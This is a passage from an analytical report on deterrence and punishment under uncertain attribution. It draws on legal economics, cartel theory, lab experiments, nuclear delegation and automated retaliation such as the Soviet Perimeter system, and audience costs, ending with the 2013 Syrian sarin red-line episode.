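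The advice is harder to follow than the Pentagon's. A government can count the attacks it has traced to Russia, but it has little direct evidence of how many attacks Iran nearly launched and then decided against. Choosing the most deterrable adversary requires estimating such abandoned attacks, and a government that was confident but wrong would direct its extra threats where they do no good.

### When wrongful convictions weaken deterrence

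Courts also punish people on uncertain evidence, and economists disagree about how much the courts' mistakes weaken deterrence. According to *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012), Ivan Png showed in 1986 that a wrongful conviction weakens deterrence as much as a wrongful acquittal, because it reduces the benefit of staying honest. The condition *g* ≤ *L* × (*a* − *f*) implies the same. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that the two errors do equal harm only if people are neutral toward risk. If people dislike risk, or mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do.

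Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that this view confuses mistakes about what someone did with mistakes about who did it. His example was speed cameras. If a camera overestimates speeds, careful drivers can be fined anyway, so they have less reason to be careful. But if it misreads license plates, a driver may receive someone else's fine whether he speeds or not. Let *F* be the fine, *e* the chance that a speeding driver escapes it, and *w* the chance of receiving a fine for another driver's speeding. Speeding then costs (1 − *e*)*F* + *wF* on average, and driving legally costs *wF*. The difference is (1 − *e*)*F*, so the risk of a mistaken fine cancels out.

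Lando's two mistakes correspond to false alarms and misidentifications, and his conclusion about their direct effect also holds in Baliga and colleagues' model. A party deciding whether to attack compares the outcome if it attacks with the outcome if nobody does, so the chance of being blamed for another party's attack on some other occasion isn't part of that comparison. Misidentification still weakens deterrence in the model when the defender blames someone else for the party's own attack and lets the party go unpunished.

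Lando considered several indirect effects and thought most were small, largely because so many people share the risk of a wrongful conviction. At a murder rate of five per 100,000, even if courts convicted people at random, each person would have only a five in 100,000 chance of being wrongly convicted of murder. This argument applies less well to states, because a handful of governments will attract most of the suspicion after a sophisticated intrusion into American networks, and each bears a large part of the risk of mistaken retaliation.

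The cancellation in the speed-camera example also requires a separate fine for each offense. Lando acknowledged that two sanctions may not be twice as threatening as one, and between states one punishment may have to cover every offense. Suppose foreign hackers use a country's servers so often that, under a territorial rule like Clarke and Knake's, its government has a 70% chance of suffering sanctions this year even if it launches no attack itself. If it did attack, the defender would have an 80% chance of tracing that attack to the same territory. If each attack is punished separately, attacking would add an 80% chance of further sanctions. If the defender can impose sanctions only once, attacking would raise the total chance of sanctions from 70% to 94%, an increase of only 24 percentage points.

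Garoupa and Rizzolli defend the older view against Lando. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, found no consensus in the field. Mungan adds that frequent wrongful convictions reduce the stigma of a criminal record by making it mean less. A government that repeatedly blames the wrong country for cyberattacks could weaken its public accusations in the same way.

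### Why the best threshold need not be "more likely than not"

In American civil courts, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. This standard, the *preponderance of the evidence*, requires a posterior above 50%. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* shows that it is generally the wrong standard, even for a court that aims only to deter. Such a court should make the difference between *a* and *f* as large as possible, so it should punish on any evidence that is more likely to arise from guilt than from innocence, however common or rare the offense is.

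For example, suppose one person in ten commits an offense, and a piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up against the guilty as against the innocent. The posterior is only 25%, so a civil court would find for the defendant, although punishing on this evidence would strengthen deterrence. Now suppose nine people in ten commit the offense, and the evidence is half as likely to turn up against the guilty as against the innocent. The posterior is about 82%, so the court would punish, although doing so weakens deterrence. Punishing on Baliga and colleagues' middling alarm neither strengthens nor weakens deterrence, and under discretion the defender does it only because attacks are so common.

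*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* is more favorable to the courts, arguing that the common-law standard, given the rules of evidence, may provide the strongest incentives for good behavior even though it does not minimize the expected number of errors. The two positions agree if a court starts every case from even odds, because any evidence that favors guilt then makes guilt more likely than not. They differ when the court takes account of how common the offense is, as a defender must when it calculates a posterior.

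The best threshold changes again if innocent people can avoid suspicion by giving up something useful. Kaplow calls this *chilling*. Doctors who fear mistaken malpractice verdicts may turn away high-risk patients, and a firm may drop a promotional price that a court could mistake for an attempt to destroy a competitor. In his model, the court should relax its standard of proof until

harmful acts prevented × (*h* − *b*) = harmless acts discouraged × *u*,

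where both numbers refer to a further small relaxation. Here *h* is the harm from each harmful act at the margin, *b* is what the person who commits it gains, and *u* is the benefit of each harmless act that people give up. If a slightly looser standard would prevent ten acts with *h* = 100 and *b* = 60, society gains 400. If it would also discourage 30 harmless acts worth 20 each, society loses 600, and the court should keep the stricter standard. A required probability of guilt doesn't appear anywhere in this comparison. Kaplow's criticism therefore applies equally to thresholds of 75% or 95%, which people sometimes use to express the stricter standards of proof.

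The left side of Kaplow's condition resembles the extra term in Baliga and colleagues' cutoff. Both depend on how many people are close to the margin and on what society or the defender saves when one of them holds back. Neither quantity matters to a court that cares only about deterrence, because both kinds of error then affect the same decision. They matter only when deterrence must be weighed against some other loss. For Kaplow this is the loss of useful activity, and for Baliga and colleagues it is the defender's loss from hitting an innocent party. A defender that retaliates against other countries may have to consider both losses. Under a territorial rule, for example, hosting companies might turn away honest foreign customers to protect their own governments from retaliation.

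Higher stakes alone don't justify requiring stronger proof for a missile strike than for a fine. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that higher stakes can make wrongful acquittals more harmful too, and that the balance doesn't change if the harms on both sides grow in the same proportion. He suspects that much of the 50% standard's appeal comes from the lack of any other obvious number between 0% and 100%. He argues that no one would decide on surgery by asking only whether the patient was more likely than not to be ill, without considering how much the operation could help or harm. The case for requiring stronger proof before military retaliation has to be that the harm from punishing the wrong country grows faster than the harm from letting the culprit go unpunished, for example because a wrongly accused country may strike back.

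A stricter standard of proof can even produce more wrongful convictions. Kaplow explains that when people have less to fear from courts, more of them engage in harmless activities that sometimes look suspicious, so more innocent people come before a judge. Kaplow (2011) modeled monitoring, investigation and auditing separately in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* and concluded that the way authorities find cases also matters. If a harmful act is what starts an investigation, stronger deterrence means fewer investigations and fewer chances to accuse the wrong person. Similarly, a defender that prevents real intrusions will have fewer to blame on the wrong country, but it will have as many false alarms as before.

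## Rules that hold because the parties will meet again

In a single encounter, a defender whose rule has stopped all attacks has no reason to punish the false alarms that remain. It may have a reason if it expects to face the same attacker again, because the attacker will conclude that the rule was a bluff if the defender doesn't punish a false alarm. Fear of that can keep the defender to its rule without any law or treaty.

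The calculation here is new, but it uses Baliga and colleagues' example of one attacker and one alarm. Suppose the defender answers every alarm at about two-thirds of full strength and so loses 1/3 on each false alarm. If it ever fails to answer, the attacker stops believing in the rule and both sides return to discretion for good. When *K*, the harm from an attack, is 1, that return raises the defender's average loss from 1/12 to 1/4 per round. By letting one alarm pass, the defender avoids a loss of 1/3 now but loses an extra 1/6 on average in every later round.

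How much the later rounds matter depends on the *discount factor*, the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. If it is 0.9, an extra loss of 1/6 in every later round is equivalent to losing 1.5 today. The defender will therefore accept the loss of 1/3 and punish, even though it knows the suspect is innocent. Any discount factor above 2/3 is enough when *K* is 1, but it has to be above 8/9 when *K* is 1/2, because the defender then has less to fear from the return of attacks. A low discount factor can reflect impatience or a good chance that the relationship will end soon, so a government that expects to leave office next year may not keep such a rule.

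### A cartel that punishes when nobody has cheated

The best-known model of a self-enforcing rule under uncertainty concerns cartels. Cartel members agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each could earn more by secretly exceeding its share. In an earlier model by James Friedman, firms respond to any suspicious drop in price by ending cooperation forever. Since firms in that model can always tell from the price whether someone has cheated, nobody cheats and the punishment never happens.

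Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel in which each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. The price can also fall because demand is weak, so a low price doesn't prove that a firm overproduced. The firms agree on a trigger price and produce their restricted shares as long as the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without a cartel, keep it there for a fixed number of periods, and then go back to their restricted shares.

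A firm considering overproducing has to weigh the extra profit today against a higher chance of setting off this price war. In equilibrium the two balance exactly, so no firm cheats. Each firm can work out that the others aren't cheating, so they all know that a low price reflects only weak demand and that every price war in the model follows a false alarm.

The firms go through with the price war because a firm that restricted its output while the others flooded the market would only lose sales. Green and Porter also explain why the firms don't all agree to ignore the low price. The firms understand that if low prices had no consequences, overproducing would be profitable, and the cartel would collapse in good times too.

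The punishment falls on every member, including those who carry it out. Green and Porter assume that the firms sell identical goods in one market, so they could not punish one member separately even if they suspected it. Punishing everyone removes the danger of blaming the wrong firm, but it also means that each false alarm harms all of them.

A price war is also an easier punishment to keep up than a military strike, because each firm is doing what suits it best once the others have stopped cooperating. Suspending a trade concession or resuming a weapons program can work the same way. But a government that strikes a country it believes innocent is doing something it would otherwise avoid, and only the value of its future credibility can make that worthwhile.

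### How long the punishment should last

An invented example shows what a self-enforcing rule costs. Two parties each receive 1 in every round in which they both comply. A party that cheats gains an extra 0.5 once. The discount factor is 0.9, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.1 if both comply and 0.6 if one of them cheats. After an alarm, cooperation stops for *k* rounds and both receive nothing. At the start of a cooperative round, the relationship is then worth

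*V* = 1 / [1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9*ᵏ*)]

to each party, which is a special case of Green and Porter's formula. Without false alarms, *V* would be 10. The last term in the brackets is the drag from punishments that nobody deserves.

Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 0.5, and an alarm postpones the rest of the relationship by *k* rounds. A party therefore complies if

0.5 ≤ 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9*ᵏ*) × *V*.

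| Length of punishment | Expected loss from cheating | Does it deter? | Value if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.41 | No | 9.17 |
| Two rounds | 0.73 | Yes | 8.54 |
| Three rounds | 0.98 | Yes | 8.04 |
| Permanent | 2.37 | Yes | 5.26 |

One round of punishment is too short to deter cheating, so the parties would never obtain the 9.17. Two rounds are enough. A permanent punishment threatens a cheater with almost five times the loss needed to deter them, and because one compliant round in ten produces a false alarm, the parties can expect to lose everything after about ten rounds. For a given alarm, they should use the shortest punishment that deters cheating.

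They can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Green and Porter mention Porter's result that the most profitable cartel of this kind restricts output less than a monopoly would. The firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer or shorter. Suppose the two parties in the example settle for a looser agreement that pays each 0.98 per round and reduces the gain from cheating to 0.4. One round of punishment is then just enough to deter cheating, and the relationship is worth 8.99, compared with at most 8.54 under the stricter agreement.

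### Harsher punishment for stronger evidence

Green and Porter considered only one type of punishment, a return to ordinary competition for a fixed time. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) examines what the members of a cartel could achieve with any punishment that treated them all alike. It shows that an optimal scheme needs only two levels of output and a division of all possible prices into two sets, so the firms never need responses that become gradually harsher as the price falls.

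Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended the analysis to a wide class of repeated games and named this the *bang-bang* property. When the parties are treated alike, the property means that after each round they either continue with the best equilibrium available to them or switch to the worst. Under certain conditions, an efficient equilibrium must have this property. They also proved that as the parties become more patient, the range of average payoffs those parties can sustain never shrinks.

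The parties can reconcile switching to the worst equilibrium with using the shortest sufficient punishment by choosing which evidence triggers punishment. A harsher punishment deters even if it rarely follows cheating, so they can reserve it for evidence that almost never turns up against the innocent. Suppose the parties receive three independent inspection reports in each round, and each report raises an alarm with the same probabilities as before, 0.1 after compliance and 0.6 after cheating.

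| Alarms needed to trigger punishment | Chance if both comply | Chance if one cheats | Shortest sufficient punishment | Value of the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 27.1% | 93.6% | Two rounds | 6.83 |
| At least two | 2.8% | 64.8% | One round | 9.75 |
| All three | 0.1% | 21.6% | Three rounds | 9.98 |

The most tolerant rule leaves almost four cheaters in five unpunished, yet it still deters cheating and wastes almost nothing. It requires the longest punishment of the three rules, but the parties would use it only once in 1,000 compliant rounds. If they punished after any single alarm, they would be worse off with three reports than with one, which made the relationship worth 8.54.

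These figures hold only if the reports are independent. If a single fault can set off all three instruments, three alarms are hardly better evidence than one, and ordinary breakdowns will trigger the longest punishment.

### A railroad cartel in the 1880s

Evidence from a real cartel is harder to interpret, because a price war can mean that the cartel is collapsing. Green and Porter's model implies that a working cartel will also have price wars, provided they end and high prices return. Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fit their assumptions quite well.

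Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the idea on the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel, with weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He estimated demand and pricing together in a model that allowed the railroads to switch between collusion and competition. He tested and rejected the simpler explanation that they never switched and that prices and quantities changed only because demand and costs did.

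Green and Porter illustrate their model with numbers they describe as roughly equal to Porter's estimates. In each week of collusion, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war. Collusion would last 40 weeks on average, with about one price war a year. The railroads would spend a fifth of their time punishing one another, even if none of them ever cheated.

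Porter's test shows that the railroads changed their behavior, but not why. Ellison (1994) reexamined the cartel to compare Green and Porter's theory with a rival one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, and to look for signs of secret price cuts. His estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter's predictions.

Other work points to causes outside the cartel. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railroads, but only when the lakes were open. The working paper *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that, while the lakes were closed, the number of weeks until they opened helped explain when the cartel lowered its rates. Unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railroads also mattered. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) adds grain prices from Chicago and New York to Porter's model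 so that the railroads' markups can vary with predictable cycles in demand.

The role of unexpected demand fits Green and Porter's model, in which weak demand causes false alarms. But a rate cut before the lakes opened may have been a planned response to new competition rather than a punishment. The railroad evidence is therefore fairly good at showing that the cartel could recover from price wars, but weaker at showing how many of those wars began with a false alarm.

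### Cooperation under noise in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can set how often accidents happen and record what each player meant to do. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money between September 2009 and October 2010. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect and pay nothing. After every round, the same pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another.

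In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when this happened to their own move. They saw their partner's move after any reversal, but not what the partner had intended. An accidental defection differs slightly from a false alarm, because the partner really did lose the benefit, and the doubt is about whether anyone meant to cause the loss.

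The benefit was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost. At 1.5, the only equilibrium is for both players always to defect, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher ratios, where equilibria with cooperation exist, they cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds. These figures cover each player's interactions with their last four partners, after people had had time to learn the game.

Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the rate of accidents while keeping the benefit at four times the cost:

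| | No accidents | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Continued cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People excused a first defection much more often when it could have been an accident, and many said afterwards that this was why. Kindness does not seem to explain their leniency, since players who shared more money with a stranger at the end of the session were no more likely to have excused a defection.

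Lenient players could also expect more points. Given how the others played at the highest benefit, a player who defected once after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points from each partner, compared with 24.0 for one who stopped cooperating forever after the first defection and 21.0 for one who always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues still estimate that 23% of players in this treatment always defected. They suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating and so never found out how much they could gain from it.

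Mild and lenient strategies are open to abuse. A partner who knows that you respond only to two defections in a row can defect every second round without risking retaliation, except by accident. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried this, but a government with an intelligence service might.

Combining leniency with a severe punishment gives better protection. Some players cooperated until there had been a defection in two consecutive rounds, and then defected forever. With the highest benefit, this strategy is an equilibrium if the rate of accidents is between about 3% and 28%, but not if there are no accidents. Without accidents, a player can defect once without being punished, because they can be sure of avoiding a second defection. With accidents, someone who defects once risks ending cooperation permanently, because an accident could cause another defection in the next round.

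FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a replication atlas entry, lists one replication of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

### How much apparent cheating a treaty should tolerate

Governments that have signed a treaty face more kinds of doubt than the players did. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of how rivals can slow an arms race, distinguishes strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Only misrepresentation is deliberate. A blurred photograph, an ambiguous clause or a military unit that ignores its orders can make a government look like a cheat even when it wants to comply.

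In *Optimal Imperfection?*, Downs and Rocke discuss a related doubt in institutions such as the European Union and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, where some members may question whether others can meet their obligations at all. A threat cannot deter a violation that a government cannot avoid, and punishing it hurts both sides without affecting anyone's decision to cheat.

These doubts are a reason to set the trigger above the level of apparent cheating that honest parties regularly produce. The Gephardt Bill, an American proposal of the 1980s, would have raised tariffs on Japanese goods whenever Japan's trade surplus with the United States exceeded a fixed level. Its supporters saw the surplus as a sign of hidden protectionism, but a surplus also varies with the exchange rate and the state of the two economies. With a low threshold, Japan would have faced the tariffs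 in many years even if its markets were open, so it would have gained little by opening them.

President Reagan was stricter in a 1985 report to Congress, arguing that arms control could have meaning only if all parties fully complied. A tolerant trigger is compatible with that demand, because the treaty can still forbid every violation and the parties can still protest small ones and ask for explanations. They reserve suspension for evidence that an honest party would hardly ever produce.

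It is safer to hold back retaliation when the evidence is weak than when the violation is small. If a treaty allows 100 missiles and everyone knows that nothing will happen below 110, some governments will build 109. If countries instead retaliate after three independent reports of a 101st missile, a government that builds one always risks retaliation. Most trade agreements deal with unavoidable breaches separately, through escape clauses that let a country suspend a concession without violating the agreement.

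The parties also have to agree on whether the trigger has been met. In Green and Porter's cartel, everyone sees the same price. But governments often rely on secret intelligence, so one government's punishment may look to another like an unprovoked violation. Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studies trade agreements between countries that each receive their own unreliable signals. To identify what the World Trade Organization adds by giving an impartial opinion on a suspected violation, he first works out what the countries can achieve without it, when a country starts the punishment phase by openly imposing a tariff.

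Wittman, in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that the better verification technology is, the less often a country will use it. A treaty's inspectors may therefore have little to do because cheating has become too risky. If a government cut their budget because they had little to do, the cheating could return.

### Why not call the punishment off?

All these rules are open to the objection that the parties could agree to cancel the punishment. When the price falls in Green and Porter's cartel, the members know that nobody cheated and that a price war will cost all of them money, so they have a reason to meet and call it off. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by departing from the plan alone, but the firms could still depart from it together. Green and Porter think a plan this complicated would probably come from an explicit agreement, so the members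 can evidently talk to one another.

Economists call this *renegotiation*. Green and Porter reply that cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. This is a convincing argument against cancelling every price war, but a less convincing one against cancelling only the current one. Still, the same proposal will be just as attractive after the next false alarm, and a member who expects it to be accepted then can start cheating now.

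In the numerical example, if the parties cancel one in three of the two-round punishments at random, the expected loss from cheating is still 0.51, just above the gain of 0.5. The relationship is then worth 8.98, more than if they had carried out every punishment. If they cancel half, the expected loss drops to 0.39 and cheating becomes worthwhile. The parties can show some mercy, but they need a way to limit it, because the case for making an exception is equally good for every false alarm.

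A short punishment is easier to carry out than a long one because the parties have less to gain by canceling it. In the example, canceling a two-round punishment would give each party about 1.6, while canceling a permanent one would give each 5.3, the whole value of the relationship under that rule. The parties would therefore be most tempted to abandon a threat to end cooperation forever.

They can also choose a punishment that benefits somebody. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* analyzes cartels whose members can observe one another's sales but not their prices, as in several recent price-fixing cases involving vitamins and the feed additive lysine. Punishments that harm all members equally cannot sustain any collusion in these cartels, but the firms can sustain it if those that sold more than their quotas compensate those that sold less. The firms that are owed money have no reason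 to waive the payment, even if they believe the extra sales were an accident. A false alarm also wastes less, since one firm receives what another pays.

Compensation requires a signal that identifies who owes whom, so misidentification becomes a danger again. It also requires a punishment that transfers something to the other party, such as money or a trade concession, whereas a retaliatory strike only destroys. If both governments privately believe the alarm was false, both would gain by calling off the strike, and the defender's only reason to go ahead is its concern for later encounters.

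## How a defender binds itself, and how the binding fails

A government may not care enough about its reputation to punish a party it believes is innocent, especially if it expects to leave office soon. But it can create other pressures beforehand by ordering its commanders to retaliate and penalizing those who refuse, handing them the decision altogether, automating part of it, or promising retaliation so publicly that breaking the promise would hurt the government.

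### Doctrine with penalties

Baliga and colleagues suggest that a branch of the armed forces could bind itself by announcing a doctrine, on the understanding that it will penalize commanders who depart from it. They don't say how large the penalties should be, so this report derives the size from their model. Suppose a commander shares the government's *v* and loses *t* if he holds back after a given alarm. Retaliating brings him *v* − (1 − *β*) on average and holding back brings −*t*, so he retaliates when *v* is greater than 1 − *β* − *t*. If the government sets *t* for each alarm equal to the extra term in the best rule, the commander will follow that rule out of self-interest. In the earlier example with two kinds of alarm, he would lose 0.3 for ignoring a strong alarm and nothing for ignoring a middling one.

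A doctrine can therefore treat strong and weak evidence differently. But the government that threatens the penalty also decides whether to impose it. If an officer holds back and the alarm turns out to be false, few governments will want to end his career for sparing an innocent country. An officer who expects to be forgiven will act as if *t* were close to zero. Foreign governments can read a published doctrine, but they can't easily tell whether its penalties would be imposed.

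Many published doctrines don't require a response. In 2011 the Obama administration reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace with "all necessary means", and in 2018 the Trump administration said it might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Both statements, which Baliga and colleagues quote or describe, widened the range of possible responses but left the United States free to do nothing. A bipartisan group of senators complained to the president that the lack of "decisive and clearly articulated consequences" was inviting further attacks.

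### Authority delegated in advance

A government can also let someone else decide. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, compare Cold War delegation of nuclear authority with proposals to do the same for cyber conflict. The title comes from instructions based on an authorization President Eisenhower gave in May 1957. The instructions allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from the president. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had the authority to launch.

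The main purpose of delegation was to ensure that an enemy couldn't prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications. Delegation removes the president's chance to hesitate, but it doesn't oblige the commander to act. It replaces the president's judgment with the commander's, and the two may differ. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Such massing would come before any violation, and it could also be an exercise or a bluff.

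In Baliga and colleagues' model, a commander who values a correct punishment 0.2 more than the president does will punish in every case where the president's *v* is within 0.2 of the cutoff. He is more willing than the president to act on both weak and strong evidence. Written conditions can restrict him to acting on certain alarms, but Feaver and Geers point out that such conditions are hard to write for situations nobody can clearly imagine in advance.

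Some American instructions for retaliation did not depend on who had attacked. A plan called Furtherance provided, under certain circumstances, for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president had been killed or could not be found. Both countries would have been hit even if only one had attacked. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions to let commanders respond to either country separately and to require them to answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

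The instructions were also secret, but a threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Publishing some details would have helped deterrence, but too many would have shown an enemy how to defeat the system. The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the delegated authority, and it still has not disclosed whether any remains.

The arrangement creates a danger of unauthorized launch because a commander who may have to act after losing contact with Washington must already have everything he needs to issue a valid order. He can therefore make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below him. A lock that only the president could open would also stop the commander from acting when contact is lost. Presidents can take back control once communications return, but Feaver and Geers expect this to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

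They think the case for delegation was much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air defense missiles, which were useful only for a very short time and would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada. A similar distinction makes sense in cyber conflict. Defenders have to act quickly, may be taken by surprise and need specialized training, the same conditions that led to nuclear delegation. According to Baliga and colleagues, recent changes in US policy let the head of US Cyber Command make many decisions about retaliation with little consultation. An officer who can disconnect a compromised network within minutes may save it. But in Solar Sunrise it took weeks to find the culprits, and authority to strike back within minutes would only have made it easier to hit Iraq by mistake.

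### Automated retaliation

A machine can carry out a threat that a person would abandon. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel makes the threat not to swerve believable. Similarly, a launch program will not take the consequences of nuclear war into account unless its designers have programmed it to.

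The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system automated the delegation of launch authority but left the launch to a person. It was therefore less automatic than the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, a nuclear arsenal that explodes on its own if the Soviet Union comes under nuclear attack. Once activated, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link had failed, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

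Requiring both an explosion and a dead link protects against a single faulty sensor, but one accidental explosion near the capital could produce both signs. The sensors that Schwartz and Horowitz list would also detect that a bomb had gone off without identifying whose it was, so the official in the bunker would have had to choose a target based on other information or an assumption made years earlier.

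The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, so the system did little to convince the United States that the Soviets were committed to retaliating. It may still have made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to test whether automated nuclear launch systems make threats more credible. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons, with or without such a system. A summary in War on the Rocks says plainly that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The research article is more cautious, reporting at least some support in all three studies but calling the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The experiments concern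 a known aggressor making a threat for gain, so they don't show how people would react to a machine that might retaliate against the wrong country.

The main objection to automation is that it could retaliate against a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not pass it on. An automatic response would have left no one to make that judgment. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that even if a person stays involved, people tend to trust computers too much, and a machine may act too fast for anyone to correct it. There is also little real data on nuclear war for training a modern system. Hackers could give the system a false alarm to start a war between their enemies, or disable it before an attack.

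### Public pledges in the model

A leader who publicly promises retaliation keeps the final decision but makes it harder to do nothing. Everyone can hear the promise, which is an advantage over secret orders and machines. But the promise doesn't easily separate strong evidence of who attacked from weak evidence.

This can be derived from Baliga and colleagues' model by adding a cost *c* that the defender pays if it does nothing after an alarm. Like the commander's penalty *t*, this cost comes off the cutoff, so the defender punishes when *v* is greater than

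1 − *β* − *c*.

The pledge lowers the cutoff by the same amount after every alarm. The best rule lowers it most where punishment deters most.

In the example with the middling and strong alarms, a defender whose *v* is 1/5 has to be willing to punish after a strong alarm to prevent the attacks worth 1/4. Once those attacks have stopped, the cutoff after a strong alarm is 0.5 without a pledge, so *c* has to be just over 0.3 to bring it below 0.2. The same pledge lowers the cutoff after a middling alarm from 0.75 to just under 0.45. A defender whose *v* is 3/5 will then punish after middling alarms too, although those alarms give no information about guilt and punishing after them deters nobody. The table gives new calculations for 960 rounds.

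| | Discretion | Pledge with *c* just over 0.3 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| Correct punishments | 200 | 160 | 90 |
| Wrongful punishments | 120 | 240 | 90 |
| Defender's average loss per round | 0.425 | 0.35 | 0.256 |

The pledge prevents as many attacks as the best rule, but it doubles wrongful punishments compared with discretion. The defender is still better off with the pledge. Its loss of 0.35 includes the penalty for breaking its word the 160 times it ignores a middling alarm. A smaller pledge would not solve the problem, because in this example a defender whose *v* is 3/5 punishes after middling alarms whatever the size of *c*.

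A better-informed public would help. If it blamed the leader only when it later learned that the suspect was guilty, the average penalty for inaction would be *βc* instead of *c*. With the attack rate in the table, the pledge would then lower the cutoff twice as much after a strong alarm, when the posterior is 50%, as after a middling one, when it is 25%. But the public usually knows less about the evidence than the government does, and a leader can exploit this by keeping an alarm secret so that the public doesn't know the pledge applied.

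### What an empty threat costs at home

When *c* is the domestic penalty for backing down from a public threat, political scientists call it an *audience cost*. Michael Tomz (2007) tested for it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* by surveying Americans about hypothetical crises. Some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict from the start, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then didn't. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat. The audience cost was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

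Historians and political scientists who studied real crises were more skeptical. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any evidence of the mechanism in crises since 1945. They argue that leaders avoid threats that would clearly commit them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* and found little evidence that these costs were decisive in any of them.

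The surveys and the histories may both be right. An experiment can show that people dislike an empty threat, but a leader who avoids making clear threats will seldom be punished for failing to carry one out. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the literature. They find more evidence that audience costs exist than that these costs are large enough to bind a leader.

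Tomz's comparison also mixes two complaints, because the president who made an empty threat both broke his word and threatened force. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated them in *Decomposing Audience Costs* and found that some people punish a leader just for making the threat, so earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Only the dislike of inconsistency helps to bind a leader, because following through won't win back the support he loses by making a threat.

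A leader with doubtful evidence also has a good excuse for backing down. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) reports an experiment in which people judged a president much less harshly for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. After a suspected cyberattack there is nearly always new information, so *c* may be smallest when the defender most needs it to be large.

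### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, President Obama said that the movement or use of large amounts of chemical weapons would cross a red line and "change my calculus". Many people took this as a threat of force, but he had not said how much use would be too much or how he would respond.

In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama asked for more facts. In June the administration said it was now highly confident and promised more support to the Syrian opposition. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that the attack had killed 1,429 people and said with high confidence that the Syrian government was responsible. Syria and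 Russia blamed the rebels. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

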